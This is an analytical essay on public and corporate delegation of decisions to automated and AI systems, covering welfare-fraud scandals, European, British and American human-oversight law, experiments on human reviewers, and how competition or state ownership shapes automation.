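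Surveys suggest that voters are wary of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. About 70 per cent thought AI should play at least a small part in looking for benefit fraud, but most wanted it to play no part in deciding how to govern the country. In Britain, 72 per cent of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, according to a survey the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes published in 2025. An EU survey from the same year found that 70 per cent of Europeans thought AI at work raised productivity, while 84 per cent thought it needed careful management.

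The American answers about fraud point to a danger. Most voters don't claim the benefits in question, so they can enjoy the savings from an automated fraud check without ever being harmed by it.

### Courts often stop failures before voters do

Australia's Robodebt scheme began with a budget promise to recover overpaid welfare. Officials used to investigate when a claimant's reported earnings didn't match tax records. From 2016 a computer did most of this work. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and the claimant was then asked to explain any difference from their reported earnings.

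A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Her income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system, which needed only arithmetic and no AI, would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits. She would then have a debt unless she could find old payslips to disprove it.

Newspapers were reporting many complaints by the end of 2016, but the government still won the May 2019 election. That November, it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it gave up the method. In 2021 a judge found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded the money it had collected, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay the victims another A$475 million.

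In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and demanded full repayment, sometimes over a missing signature. Officials used a risk model to select applications for manual review, and for years it counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The officials weren't given the reasons for its selections. People, not the model, made the harsh repayment rules. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but his party came first again in the election two months later and he stayed in office. The government has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims and offers each at least €30,000.

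A Dutch court moved faster against SyRI, a separate system that combined government records to find people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. In February 2020 it ruled that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government did not appeal.

Michigan had a similar failure under Governor Rick Snyder, who took office in 2011. *Technology and Public Law* describes how the state laid off unemployment-agency staff and bought a $46 million system, MiDAS, that treated any discrepancy in a claim as fraud. It collected more than $60 million in four years. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and found that about 93 per cent were wrong. Snyder won re-election in 2014 while the system was running.

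Voters can react much faster when a mistake affects people like them. In August 2020, after covid stopped A-level exams in England, an algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed. The government dropped the algorithm within four days of publishing the results. Hundreds of thousands of families had received the results on the same morning, whereas Robodebt's victims received their letters one at a time.

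These well-known failures are weak evidence of how automation usually goes. German tax offices have been able to assess simple returns without an official since 2017, and few people have objected. But the failures suggest that elections alone only weakly restrain automation when the people it harms are poor or few. Judges, journalists and opposition politicians did more to stop these systems, and an insulated ruler can usually silence all of them.

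### What European law counts as a decision

A human-oversight mandate is a legal rule that a person must be able to review, change or stop an automated decision. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It works in three steps:

1. Ask whether a decision about someone rests *solely* on automated processing.
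2. Ask whether it has legal effects on that person, or effects of similar weight, such as the refusal of a loan.
3. If the answer to both is yes, the decision is unlawful unless the person has explicitly consented, a contract with the person requires it, or a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards.

Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

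The word "solely" could leave the same gap for rubber-stamped decisions as China's data protection law does. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had told it that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. If the score hadn't counted as a decision, the woman would have had no protection, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

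That is close to the definition of delegation used here. But the court gave no figure for how often a bank has to follow the score, and usually only the organization that uses the system has the records.

Unlike companies, governments can also change the legal limits on automation, because a parliament can authorize automated decisions by law. German agencies, for example, may fully automate a decision if a statute allows it and the decision involves no discretion. Such a rule permits the kind of delegation Shenzhen uses for residence permits but leaves harder cases to officials.

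Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that advise a human as well as those that decide alone. It requires developers of high-risk systems, including many that governments use for benefits, policing and migration, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act separately requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

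Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a new regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Until then, Europeans have to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

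### Britain's switch from a ban to permission

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The Act makes most solely automated decisions legal, although its definition of them, as decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", sounds stricter than the old wording. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. People must be told that a machine made the decision, and they can comment on it, ask for a human to intervene, and contest it.

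The Public Law Project, a legal charity, warned Parliament that people would lose their right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where the decision uses especially sensitive data such as health records. Under the rules for police and other law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, a minister can also declare by regulation whether a particular procedure counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister under pressure to cut costs could use that power to count a very brief human check as meaningful.

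Even the old rule was not working well. The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, found inconsistent practice on human involvement. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO also spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many who automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realizing it. If organizations can delegate by accident under a ban, replacing it with permission may change their behaviour less than critics fear.

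### How American agencies met their deadline

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It treats an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. The rules still apply when a human reviews the output, unlike rules that cover only decisions made "solely" by automated systems.

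Agencies have to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a timely human review or appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The memorandum does not cover national security systems, such as those under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

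The phrase "principal basis" creates another gap. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Outsiders can't check whether that is true without knowing how often officials disagree with the AI. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in use also lacked some required information about safeguards, although agencies compiled that inventory before the deadline.

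FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the paperwork for 90 high-impact systems and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or dropped every system that fell short. The Energy Department relabelled two systems as not high-impact, which exempted them. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which use some of the most intrusive systems, had posted no update.

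So the mandate slowed some delegation, at least on paper, but it was weakest in law enforcement, where a mistake can put someone in jail.

### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasize an official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require meaningful human input. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt faulty systems and blame the person who was supposed to catch the fault. He thinks an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works, and win public approval for it, before it adopts an algorithm.

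Newer experiments mostly support the first of these criticisms. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult questions about food benefits. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set between 53 and 100 per cent. On the questions where the chatbot was sometimes wrong, caseworkers working alone got 38 per cent right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73 per cent, and a wrong one cut it by 18 points. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, reducing accuracy by about two-thirds on questions that most caseworkers would have answered correctly without help.

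The caseworkers also couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was almost zero (0.04). The suggestions still helped on average, but caseworkers using one of the best chatbots scored 76 per cent, while the chatbot alone scored at least 96 per cent.

That last result is a problem for defenders of human review. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 claims and gets 90 per cent right. Reviewers who correct 40 per cent of its mistakes and wrongly overturn 3 per cent of its good decisions will fix 400 errors and add 270. If the system improves to 95 per cent, the same reviewers will fix 200 errors and add 285, so the government would make fewer mistakes without them. Better AI therefore strengthens the case for full delegation even if the reviewers get no worse. Review may still be worth having because it gives people someone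 to argue with and hold responsible, but a finance minister may not want to pay for it on those grounds.

Whether people correct an AI's mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a pupil's work with a deliberately wrong grade. Teachers were less likely to correct a grade that was too harsh if they believed an AI had given it, but this belief made no difference when the grade was too lenient. Younger and more technologically confident teachers deferred most. If benefit officials behave the same way, they'll be worst at catching false accusations, which were the main harm in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands.

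Some reviewers do much better. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 observations in an American child protection agency, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult an algorithm that scored the child's risk from 1 to 20. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent among those children, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the scores, and a simulation suggests they also did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

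The social workers had information the algorithm lacked, such as details of the latest phone call, and they discussed each case together. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had only a question on a screen and spent less than 40 seconds on a typical one. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* suggests that early advice, condensed information and heavy workloads can lead reviewers to simply approve the advice they are given, even though their formal powers stay the same. Its evidence comes from language models playing welfare officials, so it illustrates how this can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

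Whether a mandate for human review slows delegation to AI or only disguises it depends largely on reviewers' working conditions, which most mandates leave open. Keeping humans involved takes substantial extra work if an agency has to give reviewers time and separate information, but almost none if it only has to name a reviewer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that American policymakers are making a human in the loop their default safeguard.

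### Albania's AI minister

Albania announced a bigger step than any of these countries. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama, whose Socialists had won a fourth term that May, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella already helped people obtain documents through a government website. Rama promised that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption, but he gave no details of how humans would oversee it.

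The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human politician remained legally answerable. Opposition members called the appointment unconstitutional and disrupted the session at which parliament watched Diella's first speech. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors had the head and deputy head of the state agency that built Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. By then, no contract awarded by Diella alone had come to light.

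Rama's promise appealed to voters who trusted officials even less than they trusted machines. Their distrust gave him an electoral reason to delegate, and it resembles a dictator's distrust of subordinates. Both kinds of leader also face the same risk from the people who run the software. In Albania, those people soon came under investigation by prosecutors independent enough to act against them. Engineers in a personal dictatorship might not have to fear prosecution unless the ruler wanted it.

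### Whether rivalry with China is loosening the brakes

Democracies face strong pressure to delegate to AI, but little of it comes from elections. Most comes from budgets, backlogs and foreign rivals, which autocracies face too. The constraints on delegation differ more, because a court in The Hague can cancel a government's system and a court in Abu Dhabi is very unlikely to. A democracy is therefore likely to delegate more slowly than an equally rich autocracy that wants to delegate, at least where a decision can seriously harm someone.

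Rivalry with other countries could weaken those checks. M-25-21 opens with the aim of advancing America's "global AI dominance" and directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that the country was in a race with its adversaries. Yet M-25-21 kept many of the safeguards from the Biden administration's earlier rules, according to FedScoop. So far, talk of a race has led to more targets for AI adoption than cuts in human review.

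In Europe the stated reason is competitiveness in general. The Council of the EU presented the delay to the high-risk rules as a step towards a more competitive Union, following reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Draghi had warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. European standards bodies had also failed to finish the technical standards that companies needed to comply, which would have been a problem even without foreign competition. In its *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), Britain's regulator, the ICO, likewise described the new law as an opportunity for businesses to grow and innovate.

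China is therefore one of several arguments, and it is hard to tell how much it mattered. The EU's delay will end in December 2027 unless legislators extend it, while Britain's change has no end date.

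## State-owned firms and firms under market pressure

Britain and the EU relaxed or delayed their rules on automated decisions partly to help businesses compete. The insulation argument depends on the assumptions that competition forces businesses to automate and that a state outside the market escapes this pressure. State-owned enterprises, companies that a state owns or controls, are a useful test because many do the same work as private firms while their governments protect them from rivals and bankruptcy.

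### How a market punishes a firm that keeps its clerks

Suppose two insurers each pay clerks £20 to settle a claim, and one starts using an AI system that does it for £5. That insurer can cut its prices and still earn more on each policy, so customers leave the other. The second insurer's profits fall, then its share price, until an investor can buy the company cheaply, dismiss the managers and automate. If nobody buys it, it eventually can't pay its debts and closes.

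State ownership can shield a firm from market pressure at every point. A state insurer with a legal monopoly loses few customers. Nobody can take it over unless the government sells. When it runs out of money, the treasury can cover the loss.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this last protection a soft budget constraint. He had noticed that loss-making firms in socialist Hungary hardly ever closed, because the state helped them with subsidies, tax relief, easy loans or higher official prices. The constraint is soft when managers expect a rescue, so regular bailouts change how they behave but a single unexpected one doesn't.

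Governments find it hard to stop rescuing failing firms, and Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained why in a 1995 model. Suppose a ministry has already put 100 million into a failing steel mill. Spending another 50 million would bring back 60 million, while closing the mill would bring back nothing. The rescue is then worthwhile, even though the ministry will have spent 150 million in total to get 60 million. The mill's managers can work this out in advance, so the threat of closure doesn't push them to replace anyone.

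Ownership is only a rough guide to how soft a firm's budget is. The US government rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2009, though both were private. China's leaders closed or sold thousands of state firms in the late 1990s, and by the official count state firms laid off about 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003. No election or foreign takeover forced the leaders to stop protecting these firms.

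### Why a protected firm might automate less, or more

Existing profits can weaken a firm's incentive to improve. In *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Kenneth Arrow (1962) compared a monopolist who can invent a cheaper way of making a product with an outside inventor who licenses the same method to a competitive industry. The monopolist gains only the difference between its old profit and the larger one that replaces it, while the inventor had no profit to replace and so gains all the licence income. Economists call this the replacement effect, and Acemoglu and Robinson's political replacement effect is named after it.

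Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and each unit costs 60 to make. A competitive industry charges 60 and sells 40 units. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 and earns 400.

| New cost per unit | Monopolist's profit afterwards | Monopolist's gain | Inventor's gain in a competitive industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 625 | 225 | 400 |
| 10 | 2,025 | 1,625 | 2,025 |

In the top row, the inventor can charge a royalty of at most 10 on each of the 40 units, because firms would go back to the old method if he charged more. In the bottom row, the new method is so cheap that he earns the most by setting a royalty that brings the price down to 55, the price a monopolist would charge.

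The inventor always has a stronger incentive than the monopolist, but his percentage advantage shrinks as the invention gets better, from 78 per cent for the modest improvement to 25 per cent for the drastic one. Software that lets a monopoly do without a tenth of its clerks may therefore not interest its managers much, while AI that can do most of the office's work probably will. Arrow was writing about inventing a method, but the same calculation applies to a monopolist buying a machine.

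Thomas Holmes, David Levine and James Schmitz added switching costs to the analysis. New methods often disrupt production while people learn them, and a firm that earns a lot on every unit loses more during the disruption. If moving to a cost of 50 stops production for a month, the monopolist in the example loses 400 in profit and needs nearly two months of extra profit to recover it. A competitive firm that was breaking even loses no profit.

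There is also a good case that protection helps. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with market power drive much of technical progress, since their profits pay for research and they can expect to keep some of the reward. Arrow conceded part of this. He wrote that a big corporation with many projects can act as its own insurance company, because one failure won't ruin it. A firm under pressure may lack the money to invest. A £30 million system that saves £10 million a year for a decade is a good investment, but a company that must repay its bank in eighteen months can't wait three years to recover the cost.

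Philippe Aghion and colleagues combined these ideas in 2005 and found that British firms patented most at moderate levels of competition. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, by contrast, rulers block new technology when political competition is moderate. A moderately threatened firm can hope to escape its rivals by innovating, but a ruler in the same position fears that innovation will create new rivals. Reasoning from competitive firms to rulers can therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

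### Iron mines that had no rivals for a century

For nearly a hundred years, mines around the Great Lakes supplied iron ore to the steel mills of Chicago and its region without foreign competition, because shipping ore there from overseas cost too much. In the early 1980s, steel production collapsed in Europe and America. The price Brazilian producers could get for ore sent to Europe fell by more than 25 per cent, and they began offering ore in Chicago for much less than the local price. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) uses this new competition as a natural experiment, since the mines had done nothing to cause it.

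The American and Canadian industries doubled their output per hour of work within a few years, after a decade in which it had hardly changed. Schmitz found that the usual explanations accounted for little of the increase. Closing the worst mines made almost no difference, and the technology stayed much the same.

Most of the gain came from changing which tasks each worker was allowed to do. Before the crisis, machine operators were not allowed to do even simple repairs and had to wait for a repairman. Repairmen were divided into nearly 30 job classifications, and each could do only the repairs assigned to his own. According to the mines' own studies, a mine needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators allowed to maintain their machines. At Minnesota's largest mine, repair staff fell from about half of the workforce to a quarter while the workforce halved, so roughly three in four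 repair jobs disappeared. Output returned to its earlier level.

Competition removed people from a process without any new technology to replace them, which bears more directly on delegation than a count of new machines would. Schmitz gives the example of a rule that diesel trains must carry a fireman, which kept a man in the cab after there was no coal to shovel. A ministry that keeps a clerk to sign an AI system's drafts may be doing much the same, though the clerk might at least catch a mistake.

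Schmitz doubts that the mines kept these rules for so long simply because workers enjoyed the rest. The rules also left expensive machinery idle, which he calls "money being flushed down the toilet". He suggests that groups at the mine couldn't agree on how to share the savings from changing the rules, or didn't trust each other to keep an agreement. Protection from competition let the disagreement continue. By the time the groups accepted change, owners had mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines and were considering closing others permanently.

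At the Robe River mine in Australia, determined new owners had as much effect on productivity as competition from Brazilian ore had elsewhere. The mine faced no such crisis, but in July 1986 the owners abruptly imposed new working practices. The union and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut for short periods. Over the next five years production rose by about 75 per cent and output per worker tripled, which implies that the mine needed around 40 per cent less labour.

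### Chinese imports and European factories

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, followed firms in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007, as China's share of imports grew. They compared five-year changes in industries that were more and less exposed to Chinese imports. Where China's share rose by ten percentage points, computers per worker rose by about 3.6 per cent, patents by 3.2 per cent and productivity by 2.6 per cent.

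European firms might have bought computers for other reasons, so Bloom and colleagues also studied the effect of ending textile quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Officials had set the quotas long before, so the quotas probably did not reflect the firms' later technology plans. In textiles and clothing, the same ten-point rise led to about 20 per cent more computers per worker.

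The association remained when the researchers allowed for changes in employment. They needed to check this because employment fell, and a plant can raise its number of computers per worker by sacking workers. About half of the overall effect came from firms upgrading and half from jobs moving to more advanced firms as less advanced ones shrank or closed.

The patent result has not held up. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, found coding errors in an important check and a problem with how the original study handled firms that had no patents, which was to add one to every firm's count before calculating growth. Average patents per textile firm fell by 94 per cent between 2000 and 2005, both for firms that quotas had protected and for those they hadn't, mostly because patent offices had not yet processed recent applications. Adding one changes the fall to 39 per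 cent for the protected firms and 63 per cent for the others, so the protected firms appear to have done much better. With the errors corrected, competition had either no significant effect on patents or a negative one.

Campbell and Mau's criticism does not undermine the findings on computers and productivity, which matter more here because a firm that delegates to AI only has to buy it rather than invent it. Pressure seems to be better at making firms adopt existing technology than at making them invent, as one would expect if competition takes away the profits that pay for research.

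### Robots and ownership in China

State and private firms can be compared within China. The country bought about 87,000 industrial robots in 2016, around 30 per cent of world sales. In 2019 the economist Hong Cheng and three colleagues published some of the first survey data on which Chinese manufacturers use robots. They discuss both rising wages, which put market pressure on firms, and government support for automation.

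That mixture makes robot use by ownership hard to interpret. State firms tend to be larger, to work in industries that need a lot of machinery, and to borrow more cheaply, which makes robots easier to buy. If they have more robots than private firms, protection from market pressure may not be the reason. A fair test would compare state and private firms of the same size in the same industry and see which automated faster when wages rose. Subsidies complicate even that comparison, because a private firm that buys a robot with public money isn't responding only to the market.

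### When the owner orders AI

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A month later, Chinese media reported that about 45 per cent of the central state firms, the hundred or so large companies that answer to the national government, had deployed DeepSeek's models. The commission that supervises these firms met on 19 February to press them to do more with AI. That meeting came too late to explain most of the deployments, but the commission had given the firms a similar instruction a year earlier.

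Private Chinese companies moved just as quickly. The carmakers Geely and BYD announced plans to use DeepSeek within three weeks of the release, and Tencent, which had models of its own, began testing it in WeChat's search. So a soft budget didn't visibly slow the state firms. Their owner wanted AI, and the model was free to download, so they had little need for long-term investment or patient creditors.

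American firms took longer to report using AI. The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used it in the past two weeks. About 3.7 per cent said yes in the autumn of 2023 and 9.7 per cent in August 2025. The figure reached 17 or 18 per cent at the end of 2025, but by then the bureau had widened its question from producing goods and services to any business function. The comparison doesn't show that orders work better than markets, because most American businesses are small, while the central state firms are huge and have large computer departments. In a company of 200,000 people, someone will nearly always be using AI.

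"Deployed" is also a much weaker claim than "used". A state oil company can install a model on its servers and announce it while the same people make every decision the same way as before. The supervising commission can count installations far more easily than it can check whether an engineer follows the model's advice. Managers whose careers depend on the count will prioritize what it measures, as China's mayors can under the AI Plus plan's targets.

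A private firm has some protection against this, because unused software costs money and a manager under pressure will eventually cancel it. A state firm with a soft budget has less pressure to cancel, so useless systems can survive longer there. But private managers can also gain by appearing to use AI. In 2024 the American securities regulator fined two investment advisers for claiming to use AI that they didn't have.

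The Robe River case suggests that an owner's order produces real change when the results can be measured. The new managers could count tonnes of ore and hours of work, and nobody could have faked a tripling of output per worker for long. With AI, an owner could count how many people a decision passes through before and after the system is introduced. An owner who checks only whether the company has AI may get a token change, like the AI director's vote at Kazakhstan's wealth fund.

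### A worker in Hangzhou whose job was to check AI

Chinese leaders also have reasons to slow companies' adoption of AI. In April 2026 a court in Hangzhou published a ruling that a technology company had unlawfully dismissed a worker after AI took over his job. *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) describes the ruling in the context of a slowing economy, high youth unemployment, and signs that Party planners are willing to prioritise a stable labour market.

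The worker, identified only as Zhou, joined in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor earning 25,000 yuan a month, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). When language models took over his work, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan. An arbitration panel supported his claim for more. The company sued and lost, then lost its appeal.

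The case depended on whether AI had caused a "major change in the objective circumstances", which Chinese labour law accepts as a ground for ending a contract. The court held that the phrase refers to events such as a merger or relocation. It also found that a 40 per cent pay cut was not a reasonable alternative, and that the company had not shown the contract had become impossible to perform.

An earlier Beijing case, about a man who collected map data, examined the reasons for automation more closely. The arbitration panel decided that the company had adopted AI voluntarily, to stay competitive, and could not pass the risk on to its employee. In the argument about losing control to AI, competition makes adoption involuntary, but the panel treated adopting AI to stay competitive as a free choice. Both views can be right, since a company may have no good alternative to automating and still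 be able to choose who bears the loss.

The Hangzhou court ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan (Jungco, 2026, *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*), which is between ten and eleven months of Zhou's old salary. A company that no longer needs anyone in the job would recover that sum in less than a year, so rulings like this make replacing workers more expensive but do not prevent it. They may matter more where margins are thin or a firm wants to dismiss hundreds of people at once. Published model cases guide other Chinese courts but do not formally bind them.

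Zhou matched users' questions with language models and filtered out illegal or private content to keep the answers accurate. He served as a human check on AI until AI replaced him. The ruling protected his income but did not require the company to put a person back in that position. A state can therefore protect workers from automation and still allow fewer people to take part in decisions.

### What a company's fate says about a state's

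About 8 per cent of American firms close each year. Fazal's count implies that about 0.5 per cent of states died each year between 1816 and 1945, and the rate has been far lower since. The comparison exaggerates the effect of competition, because many firms are tiny and close when the owner retires, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it all, and firms that fall behind are still much more likely to die than states that do.

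The iron mines show that competition can improve an industry without forcing firms to close, since nearly all of the improvement came from mines that survived. A ruler could likewise reform out of fear, even if states almost never disappear. But the managers in Minnesota knew exactly how far behind they were, because a customer in Chicago could quote them the Brazilian price. A ruler has no such price from which to learn that his ministries are slow, because no foreign government offers to issue his country's building permits at half the cost.

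Ministries in democracies also have soft budgets. A tax office in Ottawa has no competitor and won't go bankrupt, and if it overspends, parliament will probably give it more money. In this respect, a democratic government is much closer to a dictatorship than to a private insurer. According to the insulation argument, democracies and firms both have to delegate, but the market pressure it relies on falls on the firms.

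Some market pressure can reach a state through its contractors. If a ministry pays a private company a fixed price for each claim it processes, the company has a strong incentive to remove clerks. Medicare contractors who earn a share of what they save have the same incentive. Elected governments and monarchies both buy services this way. A ruler who wanted to keep people in the decision chain would have to employ them directly, or require them in the contract and pay for it.
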